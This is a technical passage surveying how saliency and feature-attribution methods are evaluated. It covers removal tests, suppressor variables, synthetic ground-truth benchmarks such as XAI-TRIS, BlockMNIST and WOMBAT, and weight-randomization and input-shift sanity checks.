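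Blurry maps still have an advantage in both tests. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Some of the differences were small.

The likely reason is that a network can guess the contents of scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels, but not the contents of one large gap. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% after a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither removal used any information about which pixels mattered. This may also explain much of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which, as Hooker and colleagues noticed, seem to remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation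 by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that, in a ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10, smoothing alone closed the gap between its own method and two others whose maps are naturally smoother.

### Two failures that better filling cannot cure

Zhou, Booth and colleagues, in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), point out that removal gives misleading results for an OR of two features. Suppose a website stamps its pictures in two corners, and the model's output is 1 if it finds either stamp:

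f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

For a picture with both stamps, (1, 1), removing either one leaves the output at 1, so removing one feature at a time makes both stamps appear irrelevant. A deletion curve falls only when the second stamp is removed, so the entire drop is attributed to that stamp. If a third feature x₃ has no effect on the model, removing features in the order x₁, x₃, x₂ gives the same curve as x₃, x₁, x₂. The test therefore cannot distinguish a map that ranks a stamp first from one that ranks an irrelevant feature first.

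Insertion fails in the opposite way, because adding the first stamp restores the whole output and adding the second changes nothing. The způsob of filling removed regions does not cause this failure, since an image with one stamp can look natural. IG with a zero baseline gives each stamp an attribution of ½, which describes their shared role better than either test does.

Zhou and colleagues note that retraining can make the test reject a correct map. Suppose a model uses only x₁, but x₂ would serve equally well. A model retrained without x₁ can switch to x₂ and keep its accuracy, so the test wrongly rejects a map that highlights x₁.

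The other failure concerns suppressors. In the linear example with weights of 0.703 and −0.711, x₂ is independent of the class but cancels noise in x₁. Wilming and colleagues calculated how much removing x₂ raises the squared error between the output and the class. With both features, the noise in the output has variance α²s₁²(1 − c²), where α = 0.703 is the weight of x₁. Setting x₂ to zero brings back the noise it had cancelled, and the variance rises to α²s₁². The error therefore rises by

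α²c²s₁² ≈ 0.25

from 0.23 to 0.48. (Removing x₁ raises it by 1.02.) If the test shuffles the values of x₂ between examples instead of removing them, the increase doubles, because the shuffled values also add noise of their own.

Choosing the replacement for x₂ more carefully barely helps, since the error still rises by 0.22 even when the test uses the best linear estimate from x₁. Retraining does not help either, because no classifier that uses only x₁ can be as accurate as the best one that uses both inputs.

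Removal tests therefore give higher scores to maps that highlight suppressors. Suppose the model also has a third feature, x₃, that measures the class directly but with a lot of independent noise (standard deviation 5). While x₁ is present, removing x₃ lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and removing x₂ lowers it by ten points. A map that ranks x₂ above x₃ therefore scores better, although only x₃ is informative on its own. Infidelity has the same bias. For the two sensors with f(x) = x₁ − x₂, the gradient (1, −1) has an infidelity of 0, while the activation pattern (1, 0), which correctly shows where the signal is, has an infidelity of σ².

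The artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR also contains suppressors. Its 16 features share a common source of noise, and only four carry the signal. The researchers removed the other twelve first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, and they regarded this as a flaw in the ordinary deletion test because such a poor ranking should not produce a rapid fall. But the original model did use the twelve features to cancel noise, so the fall correctly reflected its reliance on them. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features began to be removed. The shared noise affects those four features in different proportions, so a new model could cancel it without the other twelve.

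Deletion, insertion, infidelity and ROAD are all computed using the original model's outputs, so they can at best measure whether a map is faithful to the model. ROAR instead measures how much information about the class remains after the highlighted features are removed, regardless of which model uses that information. Song and colleagues construct an example in which the target is the first of two independent coin flips. A map that always highlights the first coin gets the best possible ROAR score, even if the model being explained relies on the second. ROAR does not reliably measure faithfulness to the data either, because a map's score improves when it highlights any suppressor that the remaining features cannot replace.

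### How much rankings depend on the metric

Kowsar and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods on three networks, using six metrics and 11 datasets, ten of them medical. No method was best throughout. The scores published with *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* for ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs include:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
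|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.081 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| IG | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.083 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.082 |
| Gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| IG along random directions | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.083 |

Grad-CAM, which computes coarse maps from a late layer of the network, was the best of the 11 methods on insertion and the worst on deletion. The reverse was true on breast ultrasound images.

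The researchers included IG along random directions as a lower bound, yet on ImageNet its deletion score was twice as good as Grad-CAM's. This suggests that the deletion test rewards maps both for finding the right pixels and for scattering holes across the image, which disrupts a network not trained on such damage.

The infidelity scores hardly differ between methods, perhaps partly because Kowsar and colleagues first rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1. In the two-feature example, rescaling turns both the gradient (2, −1) and the IG scores (6, −4) into (1, 0). Their infidelities, 0 and 25σ² before rescaling, both become 2σ².

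Kowsar and colleagues combine the six metrics into an average rank, and *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) similarly proposes combining rankings from many settings. An average depends on which metrics it includes. In Kowsar and colleagues' ImageNet tables, two of the six metrics have identical values for every method, so the average counts the same result twice. Averaging insertion and deletion also hides that Grad-CAM ranks first on one and last on the other.

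*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) used ROAD to rank nine methods on satellite images of burned land, and both removal orders gave the same ranking. However, five of the methods, including IG, scored so closely that the differences between neighbours in the ranking were smaller than the reported variability. IG beat Guided IG in both orders, although Guided IG had the better deletion score on ImageNet.

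Agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they are right. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored features inside the language model GPT-2 Small by their importance to a small classifier that predicts whether a film review is positive. The rankings from SHAP, IG and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They then increased each feature in turn and measured how much the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The SHAP and IG rankings each had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of these effects. Some of the gap may arise because the scores explained the classifier, whereas the intervention measured effects on the language model.

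In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed either added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. Features affected by the edit had higher attribution scores than unaffected ones 79% of the time for additions but only 52% for deletions (chance is 50%). A feature that the deletion deactivates is usually close to its baseline, so IG and gradient times input will score it close to zero.

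## Testing explanations on synthetic tasks with known answers

Removal tests favour maps that highlight suppressors, and they can't show whether a highlighted feature carries information about the target. Researchers can check this directly with synthetic data. They generate inputs in which only chosen features carry information about the target, train a model, confirm on new examples that it solves the task, and then score its maps against the chosen features.

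A model can solve a task using only some of the informative features, so a map that omits one may still be correct. Assigning importance to an uninformative feature is harder to justify, so these benchmarks are designed to penalise it more heavily than omissions.

### A linear benchmark

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* builds on the 8 × 8 simulations of Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, with the signal in the upper and lower left corners and the distractor in the upper left and upper right. Each image is the sum of three parts:

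x = λ₁ a y + λ₂ d ρ + λ₃ η

Here y is the class (+1 or −1), a and d are the layouts of the signal and the distractor, ρ is a random number independent of the class, and η is correlated noise in every pixel.

The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths and trained logistic regression on 800 images from each. The classifiers' accuracy was at chance without any signal and nearly perfect at the highest strength. The researchers scored each map mainly by AUROC, the probability that a random informative pixel ranks above a random uninformative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

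At the highest signal strength, activation patterns and PatternNet came close to 1, while LIME levelled off at about 0.6. LRP and two methods that shuffle a feature's values gave the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, more importance than the lower left corner, which contains only signal. Gradient saliency ranked just behind PatternNet and PatternAttribution among the neural-network methods scored on single images, but it also marked the upper right corner. The benchmark did not include IG.

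Activation patterns succeed partly because the test counts a pixel as informative if it covaries with the class, which is almost what an activation pattern measures when the model is accurate. The result shows that 800 images are enough to estimate the pattern well, but it is not independent evidence that a pattern is the best explanation. PatternNet's maps of single images looked much like its average map and hardly resembled the images, so they reveal little about any particular prediction.

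### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to nonlinear tasks. Their images have 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

| Task | What determines the class | Informative pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right | Both locations |
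| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it | Both locations |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L, randomly placed and rotated | The shape in that image |
| XOR | A T and an L in every image, either with the same sign or with opposite signs | Both shapes |

In the first two tasks, the location of the missing shape counts as informative because its absence also reveals the class.

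Clark and colleagues write that their choice of informative pixels agrees with the statistical association property in every task with fixed positions, but XOR is an exception because no single pixel in it is associated with the class. Counting both shapes as informative is still sensible, since together they determine the class.

Each task has three backgrounds: white noise, in which every pixel is independent; correlated noise, made by blurring white noise; and greyscale photographs from ImageNet. In correlated noise, a pixel outside a shape shares noise with pixels inside it and can therefore act as a suppressor.

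Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination and trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network, plus logistic regression on the linear task. They adjusted the strength of the shapes until the models averaged at least 80% accuracy. The accuracies suggest that the models used the correlations. On the linear task, logistic regression classified 89.7% of images correctly with white noise at a shape strength of 0.03, and 100% with correlated noise, even at a lower strength of 0.02.

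The study covered 16 attribution methods, including gradient saliency and IG with a zero baseline. It also included four controls that ignore the model: random scores, the image itself, and two edge filters called Sobel and Laplace. Clark and colleagues took the absolute values of all maps and used three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Precision** takes as many top-ranked pixels as there are informative ones and reports the share that are informative.
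- **Importance mass accuracy** is the share of the map's total importance that falls on informative pixels. A map with 3 units on the shapes and 1 on the background scores 0.75.
- **The earth mover's score** treats the map as a pile of sand and measures how far the sand has to travel to cover the informative pixels evenly. Shorter distances give higher scores.

The scores are not directly comparable between tasks. Before Clark and colleagues blurred the edges, the two fixed shapes covered an eighth of the image, but the moving shape covered less than 2%. Even a random map would therefore have a much higher importance mass accuracy on the fixed shapes.

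No method was best in every case, and the methods scored fairly similarly in most combinations of task and model. On the linear task, the choice of model made little difference. On the nonlinear tasks, the scores varied more and depended on the model in ways that accuracy did not predict. For moving shapes on correlated noise, the convolutional network's maps were generally better than the fully connected network's, although the two networks were almost equally accurate (100% and 99.5%). The fully connected network did relatively better on the tasks with fixed shapes. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but worse on most nonlinear ones, especially when the shapes moved.

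Correlated noise lowered the scores in most cases, most clearly the importance mass accuracy for moving shapes. Clark and colleagues attribute this drop to suppressors, which is what the theory predicts, but the strength of the shapes also changed with the background. That strength fell from 0.575 with white noise to 0.375 with correlated noise for moving shapes, and from 0.64 to 0.04 for the multiplicative task. Only the XOR task used the same strength, 0.1, with both kinds of noise. Fainter shapes could lower the score of a method such as IG, which multiplies by the pixel's value.

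With correlated noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method on the moving-shape and XOR tasks. The filter marks abrupt changes in brightness, and the shapes have much sharper edges than the blurred background. Because the filter uses no information about the model, its success shows that a map can score well on this benchmark merely by finding a conspicuous object, without explaining the model.

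How badly the attribution methods did also depends on the score. Most of them beat the controls on precision in most combinations. Precision is based only on the top-ranked pixels, whereas the other two scores include all the importance in a map. A method can therefore rank the shapes highest and still spread much of its importance over the background.

### Importance that leaks into an uninformative block

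A saliency map can highlight an uninformative region even when the region contains no noise for the model to subtract. For *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with lines through it, which is the same in both classes. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or the bottom block.

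Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the uninformative block almost never changed a prediction. Yet gradient saliency highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected that it highlighted the uninformative block because the digit appears there in other images, and they named this effect feature leakage. To test this, they trained new networks on images that always had the digit on top. Their gradient maps highlighted the digit and little of the other block. When the researchers moved the digit to the bottom, accuracy was only about 55%, so the new networks had not learned to detect digits there.

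The gradient correctly describes the original networks, because a new stroke in the uninformative block might look like part of a digit and change the output. Shah and colleagues accept that this is natural in hindsight, but point out that a user who wants to know which part of this image mattered will conclude from the map that the square did.

Their simplified version of the problem has ten numbers as input. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are 0. The function

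f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every example correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers, wherever the signal is, and 0 for the last five, which never contain it.

Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for infinitely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. At least one of the classifiers that separate the two classes by the widest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large at every position where the signal can occur, and zero elsewhere. Earlier theory shows that training leads to a widest-margin classifier if it converges. They do not prove that every such classifier leaks, but a trained network with 10,000 hidden neurons leaked.

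For this function, IG with a zero baseline does not leak. At the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), it gives the third number a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, because they equal their baseline values. In BlockMNIST, a black baseline would also give the black pixels of the uninformative block a score of 0, but the lines of the square could still get nonzero scores.

Adversarial training largely removed the leakage, both in BlockMNIST and in the simplified problem. The simplified problem suggests a reason. Suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.35. Subtracting 0.35 from each of the first five numbers turns their sum from 1 into −0.75, so the function above gives the wrong answer. Any other linear model that solves the task is just as vulnerable. A network can resist the attack by ignoring values between −0.35 and 0.35:

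f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.35) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.35)], summed over the first five numbers

The zeros now lie in a flat region, so only the number that contains the signal has a nonzero gradient. Shah and colleagues do not explain how adversarial training suppresses leakage in deep networks.

### PatternLocal and the width of its kernel

PatternLocal, from Gjølbye and colleagues, leaves the model as it is and tries to remove suppressors from the map. It has four steps:

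1. Optionally simplify the input, for example by grouping pixels into patches.
2. Fit a linear model with weights w to the network's behaviour around the input, using LIME, a version of SHAP or the gradient.
3. Give each training example a weight that falls with its distance from the input. The function that sets these weights is called a kernel.
4. Using the weighted examples, calculate how each feature varies with the linear model's output:

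a = Cov(x, w·x) / (Var(w·x) + λ)

The constant λ keeps the estimate stable when there are few nearby examples. The last step computes the activation pattern of the local linear model. Gjølbye and colleagues use that model's output instead of the true label because they want to explain the network, not just the task.

They illustrate the method with the XOR problem described earlier, in which x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and the suppressor x₃ = d. They state that x₃ scores zero for any kernel that depends only on distance. In their proof, the covariance of x₃ with the local output is

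σ²(w₁ − w₂ + w₃) = 0

where σ² is the variance of d. However, this calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and a kernel changes them.

Suppose all three sources have variance 1 and the kernel is exp(−distance²/2h²), where h is its width. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the whole dataset and I is the identity matrix, the covariance matrix of the weighted examples is

(Σ⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹

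For a very wide kernel this matrix is almost Σ, and the proof holds. As the kernel narrows, the matrix approaches h²I, so the examples near the input vary equally in every direction and their features are no longer correlated. Multiplying the weights by h²I only rescales them, so the map again matches the gradient up to scale.

For the input used earlier, with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, the gradient is (0.5, 2, 1.5). With λ = 0 and each map rescaled so that x₂ scores 1, PatternLocal gives:

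| Kernel width h | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Gradient, for comparison | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

Even a kernel width of 0.5, which is not extreme for features with standard deviations between 1 and 1.4, ranks the suppressor above x₁. The score of zero therefore requires a kernel wide enough to cover the whole dataset. That works here because d enters the features in the same way everywhere. If the correlations in the noise differed from one region to another, a wide kernel would mix them.

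Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on the linear, moving-shape and XOR tasks of XAI-TRIS, at several signal strengths. With fully connected networks, PatternLocal outperformed every other attribution method they tested, including gradient saliency and IG, on the XOR and moving-shape tasks. However, the edge filters matched or beat it for moving shapes on correlated noise.

The researchers tuned the settings of each method on separate images by comparing its maps with the known answers. They treated every method the same way, but methods with more settings could improve more from tuning, and gradient saliency has almost no settings. Someone working with real data would have to choose the kernel width without known answers.

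### Models with a known mechanism

In all these benchmarks, the researchers know which features carry the label but not how the trained network uses them. If a map of a tetromino image highlights the background, they can't tell from this knowledge alone whether the network depends on those pixels or the map is wrong.

*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński et al., 2026) avoids this ambiguity by setting its networks' weights by hand. Each of the 14 networks detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms, in real molecules. They are graph neural networks, in which every atom repeatedly receives signals from the atoms bonded to it. The networks made no errors across millions of molecules from the PubChem database. The correct explanation is the set of atoms in the motif.

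Matuszek and colleagues built two versions of each network, which give the same yes-or-no answers. The first outputs the largest value found at any atom. The second combines the atoms with a logical "or" whose output levels off at 1. The average AUROC over the 14 motifs was:

| Method | Largest value | Output levels off at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
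| IG, zero baseline | 0.971 | 0.999 |

The second version saturates whenever the motif is present, so both gradient methods fail but IG does not. In the first version, all three methods have trouble when a molecule contains the motif twice, because the gradient reaches only one copy.

Because the weights are known, Matuszek and colleagues could also trace individual errors. For one motif, which includes a nitrogen atom bonded to three carbons, IG failed to rank all the motif's atoms above the others in about 15% of molecules. In the molecule they examined, the nitrogen is also bonded to a fourth carbon outside the motif, and the network uses a separate counter for nitrogens bonded to four carbons.

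On IG's path, the carbon, the nitrogen and the bond between them are all scaled by α, so each carbon sends the nitrogen a signal of α³. The counter computes

ReLU(4α³ − 3)

which is positive only when α is above about 0.91. Beyond that point, each of the four carbons raises the counter, and for part of the remaining path the network's output responds. The fourth carbon therefore gets importance, although removing it from the complete molecule would leave the output at 1.

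IG's derivatives are correct here too, but they describe molecules that contain 97% of a carbon atom. Matuszek and colleagues count the result as an error because the network's rule for real molecules does not need the fourth carbon. Someone who wanted to explain the function on every possible numerical input could disagree, since the weights determine what the network computes but not which inputs an explanation should cover.

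The same rule can also produce very different maps depending on how a network implements it. For a simple motif of three atoms, IG ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules tested. Matuszek and colleagues built another network for the same motif, with extra layers that repeatedly check whether each atom has a neighbour. The check always succeeds, so the predictions stay the same, but it makes the signal depend on neighbouring atoms along IG's path. On this network, IG ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules, although its average AUROC was 0.97.

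They also built a network from more conventional layers to detect molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen). The average AUROC was 0.71 for IG and 0.79 for gradient saliency. IG missed the oxygen because the network represents oxygen as a vector of zeros, the same as the baseline.

In WOMBAT, the atoms that the network's rule requires also determine the label. The benchmark therefore tests faithfulness to the model and can't show how a method treats a suppressor. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using it to rank methods, because hand-built networks can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens in trained networks.

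### From synthetic data to real data

Shah and colleagues looked for effects like those in BlockMNIST on four ordinary image datasets, using a variant of ROAR called DiffROAR. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient saliency, kept only the top k%, and trained a new network on what was left. They did the same with the bottom k% and took the difference:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

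A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means that the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful for classification than the highest-ranked ones.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), fully connected | Positive | Positive and larger |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST), fully connected | Mostly no better than random | Positive |
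| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |
| Ten groups of ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |

The contrast between ordinary and adversarial training matches the BlockMNIST results, and leakage is a plausible cause because objects appear in different places in different photographs. But DiffROAR does not isolate leakage. As in ROAR, the positions of the remaining pixels can reveal the class, and taking the difference removes this effect only if the positions of the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels are equally informative about the class. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the gaps with random noise instead of zeros, but noise can also leave the positions visible. They acknowledge that DiffROAR also depends on the retrained networks learning the same features as the original, and they built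 a dataset with known answers for this reason.

The ranking of methods transfers less well. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions. In the examples they show, the edge filters that did well on tetrominoes failed because the lesions have no sharp edges against the surrounding tissue. PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did. Its covariances make sense only if the same position shows roughly the same thing in every image, which is a reasonable assumption for brain scans taken from a standard view. Gjølbye and colleagues expect the method to work less well on ordinary photographs, where this often doesn't hold.

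A single clear failure on a synthetic benchmark can refute a general claim, such as the claim that IG never highlights uninformative features. Benchmark results are much weaker evidence of how often a method will fail on a hospital's X-rays, because that depends on the correlations in those images and on what the network has learned. Clark and colleagues warn that a benchmark like theirs may be too strict and lead people to reject a method that suits their purpose. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* recommends that researchers run simulations that resemble their own data. One way is to add an artifact to real images, as in the watermarked photographs of cats and dogs. The researcher then controls how the artifact relates to the label, but still doesn't know which features in the rest of the image are informative.

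## Whether the map depends on what the model learned

An edge filter can outline a bird in a photograph without using any model. Many saliency maps look much like that outline, and on some of the XAI-TRIS tasks an edge filter beat nearly every attribution method. A user therefore can't tell by looking at an outline whether it reflects what the network learned or only what is in the photograph. A direct test is to change what the network has learned and check whether the map changes too.

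### Randomizing the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the trained network learned should change. They started at the output layer and worked back towards the input, in 17 steps for the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, and computed a new map of the same photograph after each step. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

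Gradient saliency passed because its maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, which produces cleaner-looking maps. It failed because those maps stayed practically the same however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Nie and colleagues, who showed theoretically that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

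In the IG and gradient times input maps, the shape of the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed close to the original. But when they kept the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. Randomizing the weights therefore changed the signs of the scores much more than their magnitudes.

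In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. Such a network can only memorize the examples, and it does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Gradient saliency maps again changed a lot. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted plausible parts of a digit. In maps from IG and gradient times input, many signs flipped but the shape of the digit remained, so an analyst could mistake a map from the memorizing network for a sensible explanation.

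### Why IG maps keep the shape of the picture

The formula for IG multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline of 0, that difference is the pixel's brightness, which doesn't depend on the network. Even if the gradients are pure noise, a bright pixel will usually get a larger absolute score than a dark one. For normally distributed random gradients, a pixel of brightness 0.9 outranks one of brightness 0.1 about 93% of the time.

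*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to an early version of the randomization results, calculates how much of the similarity this multiplication explains. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit image are black, so IG with a black baseline scores them exactly zero for every network. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two unrelated maps of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros at half their positions.

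When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between absolute scores dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. They found an average correlation of 0.42 between two sets of random numbers, each multiplied by the same digit, so multiplication by the image accounts for practically all of the remaining similarity. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. The sum of the scores also approached zero, as completeness requires when the network no longer recognises the digit, but rescaling the heatmap to a fixed brightness range hides this.

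Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, computed IG with and without the multiplication. They compared Inception's maps before and after randomization using SSIM, which measures the similarity of two images patch by patch. Without the multiplication, the similarity was about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third step on.

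The result was different for text. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the scores over this list to get one score per fragment. Positive and negative scores largely cancelled in the sum, and both versions of IG changed almost completely when the researchers randomized the weights of the language model BERT. They advise users to compare maps with and without the multiplication, although without it the scores no longer sum to the change in output.

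### How an untrained network can draw edges

Maps made from gradients alone sometimes look like edge drawings, which multiplication by the pixel value can't explain. Adebayo and colleagues trace the resemblance to convolution, the main operation in most image networks, in which a small filter slides across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. They analysed a network with one filter, a ReLU, and an output that sums the results over all positions.

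A single row of pixels is enough to see the effect. Suppose that four pixels of brightness 0.2 are followed by four of brightness 0.8, and that the filter has the arbitrary weights 0.5, −1 and 0.3. Centred on each of the six inner pixels, it gives:

| Centre of the filter | Pixels it covers | Weighted sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Pixel 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.04 | 0 |
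| Pixel 4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Pixel 5 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.46 | 0 |
| Pixel 6 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Pixel 7 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.16 | 0 |

The ReLU output is nonzero only at the position next to the edge. The gradient is therefore 0.5, −1 and 0.3 for pixels 3, 4 and 5, and zero for the others, so the map marks only the edge. With different weights the filter might be active in the uniform areas too, but every pixel deep inside such an area would get the same gradient, and the edge would still stand out.

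This map is faithful to the model, since small changes to the other pixels would leave the output unchanged. It reflects nothing learned because the network has not learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they do not derive this.

### Objections to the randomization tests

A map can also stay the same because both networks respond to the same part of the picture. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A trained network's map should therefore highlight the digit, and an untrained network's map may reasonably do so as well. ImageNet photographs, which often have one object in the middle, could have the same problem.

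They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what an untrained one responds to. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. In another, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the relevant one for each trained network. It passed the test as clearly as gradient saliency did.

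These results come from example images, with no measure of how similar the maps are, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. They don't show that its maps are informative for ordinary photographs. If a map of a centred bird looks the same for a trained and an untrained network, a user can't learn anything about the training from that map alone.

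Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests to rank methods. One reason is that noise gets an excellent score. For patches A and B from the two maps, SSIM contains the factor

(2 Cov(A, B) + C) / (Var(A) + Var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero, which the test counts as strong sensitivity to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient saliency gets a good score partly for a reason that has nothing to do with explaining the network.

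Another reason is that randomizing the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth patch of lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomization. Strongly active neurons also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of neurons is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights make the first group raise the output. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the probability of the weaker group raising the output more is at most about 6%.

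Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer inside such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A saliency map that changed completely would therefore have misrepresented the network.

In a removal test that replaced the highest-ranked patches with blurred ones, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat gradient saliency and IG. This reverses their order in the randomization test, so the two tests measure different things. The removal result is weak evidence that guided backpropagation explains what a network has learned, because blurring the main object will lower any competent network's confidence, regardless of why the method highlighted that object.

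Both groups of critics agree that nobody should use a method to study a model if its maps don't change when the model does. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization has any effect. Yona and Greenfeld worry that such a check is too weak to separate the many methods that pass it. Passing also doesn't show that a map is faithful to the data. The gradient of x₁ − x₂, for example, depends entirely on the weights but still highlights a suppressor. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs, one that uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise and one that avoids the biased similarity scores.

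### The constant-shift test

The randomization tests change the model and keep the input. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) instead changed the numbers that encode the input and adjusted the network so that its weights and predictions stayed the same. They argue that a good map should then stay the same too.

If a constant m is added to every input, a neuron that computes w·x + b can compensate by changing its bias from b to b − w·m. For example, take f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ at the input (3, 4), where the output is 2. Suppose that a new data format adds 10 to x₁. The function g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 20 gives the same output of 2 at the recoded input (13, 4):

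| Method | Original format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (6, −4) | (26, −4) |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | (6, −4) | (26, −4) |
| IG, original baseline recoded as (10, 0) | (6, −4) | (6, −4) |

Completeness holds in every IG row. In the new format, g(0, 0) is −20, so the output changes by 22, which is the sum of the scores 26 and −4.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. Gradient saliency, guided backpropagation and PatternNet gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input, LRP and IG with a zero baseline gave different ones. IG gave identical maps when its baseline was a black image, with every pixel set to the lowest value in each dataset, because that value shifted with the data.

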